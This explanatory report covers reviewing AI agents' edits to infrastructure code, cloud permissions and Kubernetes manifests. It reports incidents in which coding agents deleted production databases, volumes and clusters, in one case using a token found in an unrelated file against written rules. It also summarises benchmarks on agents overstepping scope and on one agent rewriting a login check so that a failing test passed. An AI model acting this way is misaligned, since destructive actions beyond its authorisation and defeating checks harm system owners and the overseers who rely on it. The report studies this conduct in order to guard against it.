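# Reviewing AI Agents' Changes to Infrastructure Code, Cloud Permissions and Deployment Manifests

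## How does infrastructure code change running systems?

Infrastructure as code consists of files that describe cloud resources. A tool reads these files to create, change or delete the resources. Cloud resources are things a company rents from a provider like Amazon Web Services (AWS), such as virtual machines, databases, disks, private networks and firewall rules. Engineers can set these up by hand in the provider's web console or by typing commands. If they write the settings in files, they can keep a history of them, reuse them for a second system, and review a change before it takes effect. AI coding agents now write and edit these files. Reviewers need to know what an agent's change will do to the running system, but they often cannot tell this from the text alone.

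Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the most common tool in the research on this subject. For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision by a project's maintainers) involving any of five infrastructure tools. Of the 349,975 they collected, 291,804 involved Terraform.

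Terraform files are declarative, meaning they describe an end state without the steps for reaching it. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* contrasts this with procedural languages, where the programmer writes the steps. A procedural script might contain the command "create a server", and running it twice could produce two servers. If a declarative file describes one server, Terraform creates it if it doesn't exist, changes it if its settings differ, and does nothing if everything already matches. The same file can therefore have different effects on different days, depending on what already exists. According to HashiCorp's *Create and manage resources overview*, applying the code also destroys any resource that Terraform has on record but that has been deleted from the code.

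### One server, from code to apply

HashiCorp's beginner tutorials follow a single virtual machine on AWS. In one of them, *Create infrastructure*, the configuration file has an `aws_instance` block named `app_server`, which specifies a disk image to boot from, a size (`t2.micro`) and a name tag. When the user runs `terraform apply`, Terraform prints the planned changes (1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy) and waits for the user to type "yes". It then sends the request to AWS through a provider, a plug-in that translates the code into calls to the cloud company's programming interface. Fourteen seconds later the machine is running, and AWS has given it its own identifier, `i-0c636e158c30e48f9`.

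Terraform writes that identifier into its state, the record of which real resources correspond to which blocks of code. Every later step relies on the state because the code has only the name `app_server` and AWS has only the identifier. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains why Terraform needs this link between the two. If an engineer deletes the block, the state still has an entry for the server but the code doesn't, so Terraform plans to destroy the machine. If the team loses the state instead, Terraform has no record of having built the server in the code, so it plans to build another. By default, Terraform stores the state in a file on whichever computer ran the command. HashiCorp's *State* warns that a team can lose it that way, and recommends shared remote storage.

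Now for a small change. HashiCorp's *Manage infrastructure* previews a bigger size for the same machine. The tutorial supplies the new size on the command line. Written into the file, it would give this diff (the lines added to and removed from files by a proposed change):

```diff
-  instance_type = "t2.micro"
+  instance_type = "t2.large"
```

The command `terraform plan` works out what this would do, in a sequence that HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out:

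1. Terraform asks AWS for the present settings of the resources it manages and brings its state up to date.
2. It compares the code with that state and notes the differences.
3. It proposes the actions that would make the real resources match the code.

The result is the plan, Terraform's computed list of the resources it would create, update, replace or delete. Making a plan changes nothing in the cloud. For the bigger server the totals are 0 to add, 1 to change and 0 to destroy, and the plan marks the server as an update in place. It also marks the server's public address and host name as values that Terraform will know only after the apply. Neither of these appears in the diff, and a program with the old address written into it could lose contact with the server. (HashiCorp's commentary under this output describes the change as a replacement of the server. The plan lists an update in place,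 and the plan is the better guide.)

Changing the disk image is also a one-line edit, but it does much more. AWS cannot change the image of an existing server, so in HashiCorp's *Change infrastructure* Terraform destroys the server and creates a new one. This is called a replacement, and it happens when the provider cannot change a setting in place. Moving the server to a new private network also causes a replacement. The user adds a ready-made module of network code and two lines in the server's block, and the plan lists 16 resources to add, 0 to change and 1 to destroy. Terraform deletes the old server, which takes 31 seconds, then builds most of the network, then the new server. HashiCorp describes the new location as a public part of the network, but the code selects a private part and the server gets a private-range address, so even a tutorial's description of a change can differ from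 its effect.

Replacing a web server that keeps nothing of value on its disk causes a short outage. Replacement is riskier for a stateful resource, which is one whose deletion can lose data, such as a database, disk or storage bucket. For example, a replacement database may have all the correct settings but contain no records.

The apply step carries out a plan on real infrastructure. By default, `terraform apply` makes a fresh plan and asks for approval, but HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents two ways to skip the prompt. A user can pass the `-auto-approve` option or a previously saved plan file, since Terraform treats passing the file as approval. The advantage of a saved plan is that Terraform performs exactly the actions in it. If the reviewer instead reads a preview and someone later runs a fresh apply, other changes to the system in between can alter the outcome. The `terraform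 destroy` command also asks for confirmation, and HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* likens it to deleting every resource from the code and then running an apply.

All this assumes that changes go through Terraform, but some are made outside it. These cause drift, a difference between real infrastructure and its recorded state or code. In HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, a user runs a few AWS commands that create a new firewall group, open port 8080 in it, and attach it to a server in place of the group that permitted remote login. The code still names the old group, so the next ordinary apply, which might be for somebody else's unrelated edit, would try to restore the old group and close port 8080. That reversal would appear in the plan but not in the diff of that edit.

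### Who may do what

Infrastructure code can also set permissions. On AWS these take the form of IAM policies, documents of identity and access management rules that say who may do what to which cloud resources. Here is a short one for a storage bucket full of invoices:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:user/Dana" },
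      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*",
      "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:SecureTransport": "false" } }
    }
  ]
}
```

Each AWS policy statement has an effect, which is either Allow or Deny. The principal is the user, role or account that makes the request, and an asterisk stands for everyone. A policy attached to a user or role instead of a bucket leaves out the principal, since it can only be that user or role. The action is the operation, here fetching a file, and the resource is what the operation acts on, here every file in the bucket. An optional condition limits when the statement applies. The second statement applies only to requests sent over an unencrypted connection.

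AWS decides whether to grant a request using a few rules (AWS, 2025). By default, it refuses every request except those from the account's all-powerful root user, so any other request succeeds only if a policy explicitly allows it. An explicit deny overrides any allow. Dana can therefore fetch an invoice over an encrypted connection. Over an unencrypted one, both the allow and the deny statements match her request, so AWS refuses it. Her colleague Omar can't fetch the invoice over either connection, because no policy mentions him.

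Omar is refused only because no policy allows him to read the bucket. If an administrator of the same account later gives him a policy that does, he can read it, even if the policy above hasn't changed. An explicit deny would still block him even with the new policy. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives the example of a policy that lets someone read IAM settings but denies access to IAM reports. Adding another policy that allows access to the reports doesn't override the deny.

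A change widens privileges if it would allow some request that was previously refused. The size of the edit is a poor guide to whether this happens. Replacing Dana's name with an asterisk would give anyone on the internet access to the invoices, unless another control blocked them. Deleting the second statement adds no permission to the text, but it widens access because Dana's unencrypted requests would now succeed. Deleting only the condition from that statement would instead lock everyone out. AWS also has nine types of policy, some of which only limit what others grant, so a reviewer looking at one file may not see everything that determines access. A reliable check has to compare the requests that the policies permit before and after the change.

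### Clusters that keep correcting themselves

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. It runs them in small units called Pods. A manifest is a file that declares the desired state of objects in the cluster, such as a Deployment that specifies three copies of a web server.

So far this resembles Terraform, but Kubernetes acts continuously rather than only when someone runs it. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares controllers to a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off to bring a room closer to the temperature a person has set. Each controller is a loop that watches some type of object and works to bring the cluster closer to what the object declares. For example, when someone creates a Job, an object that stands for a task to run once and finish, the Job controller sends a request to the API server, the cluster's central interface, to create Pods for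 it. Other components start those Pods on particular machines, and the controller marks the Job as finished when the work is over.

If an operator deletes a Pod by hand and that Pod belongs to a Deployment, a controller creates a replacement, as LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* describes. To remove the Pod permanently, the operator has to change the Deployment. Mistakes persist for the same reason, because controllers work to keep the cluster matching its manifests even when a manifest is wrong. Some controllers also call storage services or request more machines from the cloud provider, so a manifest can have effects outside the cluster.

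### Where an agent can act, and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands through tools to complete a task. It can act on infrastructure by editing a file, opening a pull request, running an `apply` command, or calling a cloud API directly.

The ways an agent can change infrastructure differ in how many checks stand between the agent and the live system. An edited Terraform file does nothing until someone applies it. A pull request lets other people object, but merging it may start a Terraform run, as in an AWS training workshop where the run then waits for a person to confirm it. An agent that runs apply itself can add `-auto-approve`, and then nobody else sees the plan. A direct call to the cloud, like the commands that swapped the firewall group, involves no Terraform plan and causes drift. The main remaining barrier is then the IAM policy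 on the agent's credentials. AWS applies those permissions in the same way to the console, the command line and the API, so an agent with an engineer's credentials can generally do what the engineer can.

Agents already take part in this work on a large scale. Barrak and colleagues examined pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026 that appeared to come from humans. After excluding those from simple automation bots, they found traces of an AI agent in 12.3% of the rest, and the share was growing.

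A bad change can cause three kinds of harm. It can lose resources or data, as when a replacement deletes a database. It can widen access, so that a person or program can read, alter or delete something that was previously off limits. Or it can expose a service, for instance by opening a firewall so that the whole internet can reach a machine meant only for internal use.

An ordinary application bug is usually easier to undo than a bad infrastructure change. If a shop's checkout page adds up prices wrongly, the team redeploys the previous version and the page works again, though some orders may need correcting. Barrak and colleagues point out that an infrastructure change, once applied, can open a network path, grant a permission or start up costly resources. Restoring the old code does not always reverse these effects. If a change deletes a database, reapplying the old code creates a new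 database, but the records return only if a backup survived. Restoring an access policy closes the access again, but it does not recover files that somebody copied in the meantime or remove an account that an intruder created. However, application bugs can also corrupt records and leak secrets, and many infrastructure mistakes, such as a server of the wrong size, can be fixed by another apply.

The harm a mistaken change can do also depends on its blast radius, meaning the systems, data and users it can affect. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (Yi, 2024) describes a setup that a small company may well start with, in which every product and both the test and production servers share a single AWS account. One developer's mistake can then affect all of them, and so can an agent's.

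## What has happened when agents changed live infrastructure?

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), by Alexey Grigorev, is the fullest public account of an agent destroying infrastructure through Terraform. Grigorev manages the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard scores. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it worked on a different website, and it deleted the platform.

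### DataTalks.Club

Grigorev was moving the other site, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He told Claude Code to add it to the Terraform code that already managed the course platform, so that the two could share a private network. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. From then on, a Terraform command meant for the new site could also affect the course platform.

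He had also recently changed computers, and the Terraform state was still on the old one. The evening then went like this:

1. At about 10 pm Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Without the state, Terraform began building everything in the code from scratch.
2. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked the agent why, and cancelled the apply partway through. Some duplicates already existed by then.
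3. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the cleanup that way and would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead. At about 11 pm Terraform deleted the database, the private network, the application cluster, the load balancers and the machine that administrators used to log in.

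Nobody reviewed the Terraform plan before the first apply that night. Grigorev writes that he let the agent run both commands instead of going through the plan himself. A plan made without any state lists creations and no deletions, so this one would have looked odd only to someone who knew the platform already existed. His timeline describes the later destroy command as auto-approved, which skipped the usual confirmation, and he mentions no review of the deletions. The old state was in place by then, so a list of the deletions would have included the production database.

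The deletion also removed the nightly snapshots that should have made this a short outage. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. A single table, which held course answers, had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that without that snapshot, he would have permanently lost the records of older courses.

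Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup works. He moved the Terraform state to shared storage and turned on deletion protection, which blocks deletions until someone switches it off. Claude Code can no longer write files or execute commands in his Terraform work. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

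### PocketOS

Two months later an agent deleted another company's production database without touching a configuration file. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and hosted its data with a cloud provider called Railway. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a disk that holds a service's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

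Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from guessing, and from running destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane later showed these rules on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which many people read as a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible reason afterwards whether or not that reason played any part. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, makes the same point and recommends demanding the session logs.

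More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest PocketOS backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some summaries still reflect the situation at that stage. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss".

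Both companies later said that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery. In a later ABC News report, Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes. Cooper counts from when he and Crane connected, so the figure excludes the earlier outage. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer has all its data back. Little or no data therefore seems to have been permanently lost, although the rental firms still spent a weekend without their records.

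Crane and Railway disagree more about why the backups seemed to be gone. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He agrees that the API deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

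This behaviour was known before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated.

### Amazon's Kiro and Cost Explorer

Amazon and the press disagree about an agent's role in an AWS outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026, according to Reuters, that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder.

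Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event was extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, places that region in mainland China. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

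The two explanations of the Cost Explorer outage are compatible, since Kiro could have chosen to make the deletion and a role with too many permissions could have allowed it. Amazon does not describe Kiro's actions in its statement, but it says it added mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that an engineer could previously get such access without a colleague's approval.

### Kubernetes cases from June 2026

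Agents have also damaged Kubernetes clusters, both by running commands directly and by editing manifests. HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (10 June 2026) describes a case involving direct commands. Its author gave Claude Code access to the company's production cluster through `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, while his plane waited to take off. By shortly after take-off, the agent had deleted the CI system, which automatically builds and tests the company's code. He spent half the flight rebuilding it, with colleagues sending him passwords and keys by WhatsApp. The post gives neither the agent's task nor the exact command.

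HelixML then removed the agent's access to the cluster and let it only open pull requests. A person merges them, and a controller called Flux applies the merged changes. When an alert warned that a storage volume was over 90% full, the agent proposed a one-line change to increase its size from 8 to 20 gigabytes. The author merged it, and the volume grew without downtime. The post also promotes HelixML's own agent product, and one successful resize is weak evidence for the method.

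The damage on 29 June came through an edited manifest. In *How I took down prod* (2026), an engineer writing as blendedlabs describes asking an agent why a service kept failing to deploy. The agent found two blocks in different files that defined the same thing, said it would remove one, and pushed the change to the shared repository before the engineer could stop it. This team also used Flux, which checked the repository every few minutes and deleted from the cluster anything missing from the files. The removed block was the root configuration, which listed everything else Flux managed, including Flux itself.

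Another commit restored the block four minutes after the bad commit, but Flux had already deleted its own configuration and could no longer read the correction. The engineer had to apply the restored files by hand, and everything was running again about 11 minutes after he spotted the problem. He mentions no lost data, but his account describes the services as "frozen" in one passage and deleted in another, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

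According to its abstract, the DevOpsDays talk *The Day Claude Code Deleted My Cluster* tells a similar story about an agent with full access to a deployment pipeline. The abstract gives no date and too little detail to identify which action caused the harm.

### Which check could have stopped each one?

| Case | Act that did the damage | Reviewed plan | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | `terraform destroy` with an old state file | Yes, the deletions would have included the database | Yes, if it separated the duplicates from the real platform |
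| PocketOS | One direct API call | No, the call involved no plan | Yes, if the token could not delete volumes |
| Cost Explorer | Reportedly, deleting and recreating an environment | Unclear, since neither account mentions a plan | Yes, on Amazon's account |
| HelixML | Direct action on the cluster | No, the agent acted without one | Yes, by withholding permission to delete |
| blendedlabs | A pushed commit, which Flux then carried out | Yes, if it listed what Flux would delete | Yes, by stopping the agent from pushing to the live branch |

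A permission check could have helped in every case, but some of those checks would have been harder to set up than they appear in the table. Grigorev had asked his agent to delete things, so he could not have denied it all delete permissions. He would have needed a rule that separated the duplicates from the originals inside one AWS account. A second account for the new website would have made that much easier, provided the agent had no credentials for the first. Grigorev is now considering separate accounts for development and production.

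PocketOS had a similar problem. Abdelwahab writes that Crane's token had the broadest scope available and that Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment. A token limited to staging should have blocked the call. But Crane needed the token to manage domains for the company's services. If those services were in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token that could change domains but not volumes would have been safer, but Crane says Railway's tokens had no limits by operation. He could also have kept the token somewhere the agent could not read it.

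HelixML's author gave an agent a `kubectl` credential that could both resize a volume and delete a whole section of the cluster. HelixML argues that `kubectl` access is always this broad, but Kubernetes lets administrators grant permission to modify objects without permission to delete them. An agent with that narrower permission could still break a service by changing its settings.

Pull requests alone might not have saved the cluster at blendedlabs. HelixML's author says he can review a one-line diff in ten seconds, but the fatal commit was also a small edit with a plausible reason, removing a duplicate. A reviewer who read only the text might well have approved it. A list of the objects that Flux was about to delete would have been much harder to approve without a closer look.

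### Why these cases give no rate

Publicised accidents cannot show how often agents damage live systems. Calculating a rate would require counts of all such accidents, including unreported ones, and of all the times an agent worked on live infrastructure, and neither count exists. The AI Incident Database's entry on DataTalks.Club, *Incident 1424*, is based on two reports, one of which is Grigorev's own post. The entry might not exist if he had kept the loss to himself.

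Dramatic failures are also more likely to become public. All five cases in the table involve deletions, which people tend to notice quickly because something stops working. No agent was reported to have widened an IAM policy in these cases, but that is weak evidence of how often agents do so, because an overly broad policy can go unnoticed for months without breaking anything.

The cases also do not show that agents are more dangerous than people. The customer on Railway's forum reported personally deleting the wrong volume, and blendedlabs recognised the cause of the June outage at once, having made the same mistake before.

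## How often do agents widen access, threaten data or exceed their task?

Nobody has counted how often agents damage live infrastructure, but researchers have measured related behaviour. One team compared infrastructure pull requests from agents and people, and found that both broadened permissions in very roughly one request in ten, with no clear difference between them. Other teams gave agents tasks in isolated test environments and recorded how often they did something the user had not authorised. In two of these experiments, this happened in 0.2% to 46.3% of runs overall, depending on the combination of model and agent software, and much more often on some kinds of task.

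### What agents propose in pull requests

Barrak and colleagues sorted 349,156 infrastructure pull requests into four groups by author:

- Disclosed agents account for 3.1%. An agent's own account opened the request, or the request carried an agent's signature.
- Undisclosed agents account for 8.0%. The request itself did not name an agent, but at least one commit (a saved set of changes) contained a trace of one, such as a line listing Claude as co-author.
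- Automation bots account for 31.8%. These are simpler programs that mostly update version numbers.
- People account for the other 57.1%, as far as the researchers could tell.

The undisclosed group is broad because one marked commit is enough for inclusion, even if a person wrote all the others. The human group probably also contains agent work that left no trace, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are. The search rules come from Khosravani and Mockus (2026), who looked for agents across more than 180 million code repositories in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. In one data set they found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code, but a search for the agent's own account would have found only 28,154 of them. In data up to December 2024, 28,909 projects had a configuration file for Cursor, but no commit carried its signature.

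To find out what the changes did, Barrak and colleagues used a smaller set of requests, which excluded copied projects and deliberately insecure demonstrations and capped the number from any one repository. They removed anything that identified an agent, then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna label 231,151 requests from their titles, descriptions and diffs. The model recorded the type of change, whether the change broadened permissions, and whether it might destroy a stateful resource. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same requests as a check. One of the researchers also labelled a random sample without seeing either model's answers, and the team used the disagreements to correct the overall shares.

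| Share of requests that | People | Undisclosed agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| broadened permissions | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| might destroy a stateful resource (tentative) | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

Undisclosed agents seem to broaden permissions more often than people do, but the study does not establish a difference. The correction depends on a small human sample, and when the researchers simulated their method, the usual 95% intervals for types of change contained the true value only 81% of the time. They therefore accepted a difference only if it also held under wider intervals, and this one did not.

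Agents' requests are also longer than people's, with a median of 302 changed lines for undisclosed agents and 247 for disclosed agents, compared with 71 for people. A longer request has more room for a new permission, so similar shares of requests that broaden permissions could mean that agents do this less often per changed line.

Broadening a permission is often the right thing to do. A new program that reads invoices needs permission to read them, but the "permission-broadening" label covers both that change and a policy that opens the storage bucket to everyone. New resources commonly need access to something. Consistent with this, 24.1% of agents' requests that added new resources to an existing module broadened permissions, compared with 10.4% of those that changed existing settings and 1.1% of version upgrades. Within the same repositories, maintainers merged permission-broadening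 requests from undisclosed agents 1.6 percentage points less often than people's, a gap small enough to be chance.

The destructive label provides much weaker evidence than the permission label. Before relying on GPT-6 Luna, the researchers tested it on 240 requests that two of them had labelled by hand. They drew firm conclusions only from labels with at least ten true examples and reasonable accuracy. The permission label met this standard, but the destructive label had only three true examples, so a single miss would have cut the measured detection rate from 100% to 67%. The table therefore doesn't show that agents threaten data less often than people do.

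With that caution, some types of change seem to deserve a closer look. The label applied to 27.9% of agents' removals, 25.3% of their migrations (moves to another platform, tool or storage location for state) and 15.2% of their refactorings, which are meant to reorganise code without changing what it deploys. Removals and migrations together are only about 8% of undisclosed agents' requests. The figures by type cover only agents, so they do not show whether people's migrations are any safer.

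GPT-6 Luna also assigned both labels from the diffs alone, without the Terraform plan or state, so it could not check whether a resource existed. Removing the code for a database that was never deployed puts no data at risk, for example, but the model could still have labelled it a threat. It may also have missed some harmful changes, because it had to judge whether Terraform would replace a resource without seeing the plan, and whether access would widen without seeing policies outside the diff. The shares therefore estimate what the changes could do, and may be too high or too low.

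In the study's closest comparison of agents and people, Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 pairs of Terraform requests for AWS, one from an agent and one from a person, in the same repository and at most 90 days apart. They looked for six "sustainability smells", settings that may waste resources or make the code harder to manage. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4% of the pairs and people in 10.3%. The most common was Terraform state with no shared remote storage, at 7.7% for agents and 7.6% for people, the same weakness that left the DataTalks.Club state file on an old computer. No matched comparison of this kind exists for permissions or deletions.

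### What agents do with vague instructions

A pull request shows only what somebody decided to submit. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when nobody is checking. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks from the daily work of running software, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a deployment or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a real incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. The agents worked in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off.

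For each task, the team kept the environment the same and changed only the wording of the request, along three axes:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- The target also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. The request places the work either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

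This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. Only two of the 32 versions fully specify both the action and the target, so the average rates come mostly from vague requests.

A program then compared the environment before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and excess scope if the agent did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command. An overstep is a run with either fault. A safe success is a run in which the agent did only what was intended.

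| Agent software and model | Runs in which it acted | Oversteps, share of all runs | Oversteps, share of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 56% |

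The last two columns are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract gives 55.8–67.8% as the share of runs that crossed a boundary, but according to the body of the paper, this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped most often across all runs because it nearly always acted, but when it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than most of the other models. It asked the user a question in only 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code.

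Unclear targets did the most harm. When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest targets, safe successes fell to 8.6% and wrong targets rose to 75.1%. This is partly because an agent that guesses among several candidates will usually guess wrong. But the agents could have chosen not to guess, and with the vaguest targets they still acted in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs, depending on the configuration. Vague intent mattered less. Between the clearest and vaguest wording of the intent, safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which agents acted.

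Blast radius barely changed the agents' behaviour. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. When they acted, they succeeded safely 42.4% and 43.0% of the time, respectively. A careful engineer would presumably be more cautious with production. But the test has only two levels of blast radius and conveys the danger only through the prompt's wording, so agents might respond more to stronger signs of it.

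Agents exceeded the needed scope most often on the tasks closest to live infrastructure. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the seven other categories. Ji and colleagues attribute this to what the agents had to edit, since deleting a branch affects one object, while a change to shared routing or alert settings can affect services the user never mentioned.

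The 77.2% figure rests on few tasks. The paper lists seven in that category, but its limitations section says there are only three, and the researchers describe the result as a trend rather than a precise estimate. The agents also worked with simulated versions of `kubectl` and Helm, another Kubernetes tool. These were designed to accept the same commands and return the same kinds of output as the real tools, but a simulated cluster has less of the surrounding detail that an agent could use to identify the right target. Each task has a single approved action, so the scoring may penalise sensible alternatives. Two of the three models are small and cheap, and stronger models may behave differently. None of the 69 listed tasks involves editing an IAM policy, so the results are evidence about wrong targets and excess scope rather than about cloud permissions.

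### What agents do when extra actions are within reach

Agents also overstep on ordinary requests, and the software around the model seems to matter a great deal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the user has not authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and that changes something or reads sensitive data. In one of the paper's scenarios, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

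The researchers wrote 101 starting scenarios and varied them by program to produce 500. Each contains traps, meaning actions outside the user's authorisation that a set of fixed rules can detect. To check that a scenario could tell careful behaviour from careless, they ran it against three scripts, and kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the reckless one. They then tested four agent products with six models, in 15 combinations and about 7,500 runs. On average, agents set off at least one trap in 10.8% of runs. Three of the models ran in all four products:

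| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed more tasks (74.8%, against 69.9% for Claude Code), so its lower rate did not come from doing less of the work. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenHands asking before it continues. However, their published settings turn off confirmation in OpenHands, as in the other products, so it is unclear which feature made the difference.

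The results by type of trap are more relevant to access and data. In a repeat of the experiment with newly generated scenarios, Claude Code set off no traps in the scenarios about destroying data, while Gemini CLI set off at least one in 12.8% of its runs on these. Agents set off traps more often in the scenarios about weakening a safeguard, in 36.7% of runs for Claude Code, 35.3% for Gemini CLI, 25.6% for Codex CLI and 3.3% for OpenHands. In one of these scenarios, the user asks the agent to fix a test failing with an "unauthorized" error. Claude Code, again with Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the login check to let everyone through and left a comment where the real check should go. This was application code, but an agent could make the same kind of repair to an IAM policy when a deployment fails for lack of permission. Each type has at most 30 scenarios, so the percentages are rough.

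The rules also raise some false alarms. Two people reviewed 50 runs, including 25 that the rules had flagged, and agreed with 19 of the flags. All six false alarms came from one type of trap, involving files that change after a program checks them but before it uses them. That type produced nearly a fifth of Claude Code's flagged runs in the repeat, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones. The reviewers found no oversteps that the rules had missed.

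Telling the agent what it may do can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 hand-picked scenarios, identical except that one stated the authorised scope, and tested both in Claude Code. Removing the statement raised the rate of oversteps from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. They warn test designers that if the prompt lists what is off limits, the agent only has to follow the list, and the test no longer measures whether it can work out the limits for itself.

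The effect was far smaller in the full set of 500, where the researchers also varied four other features of the scenarios. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the rate was 11.8% when the prompt stated the limits and 14.4% when it did not. The 2.6-point gap could easily be chance. Results in the smaller set also varied widely between repeats. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one repeat and 6.6% in another. A written scope takes little effort and is probably worth including, but these results give little reason to rely on it as the only safeguard.

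### Newer models

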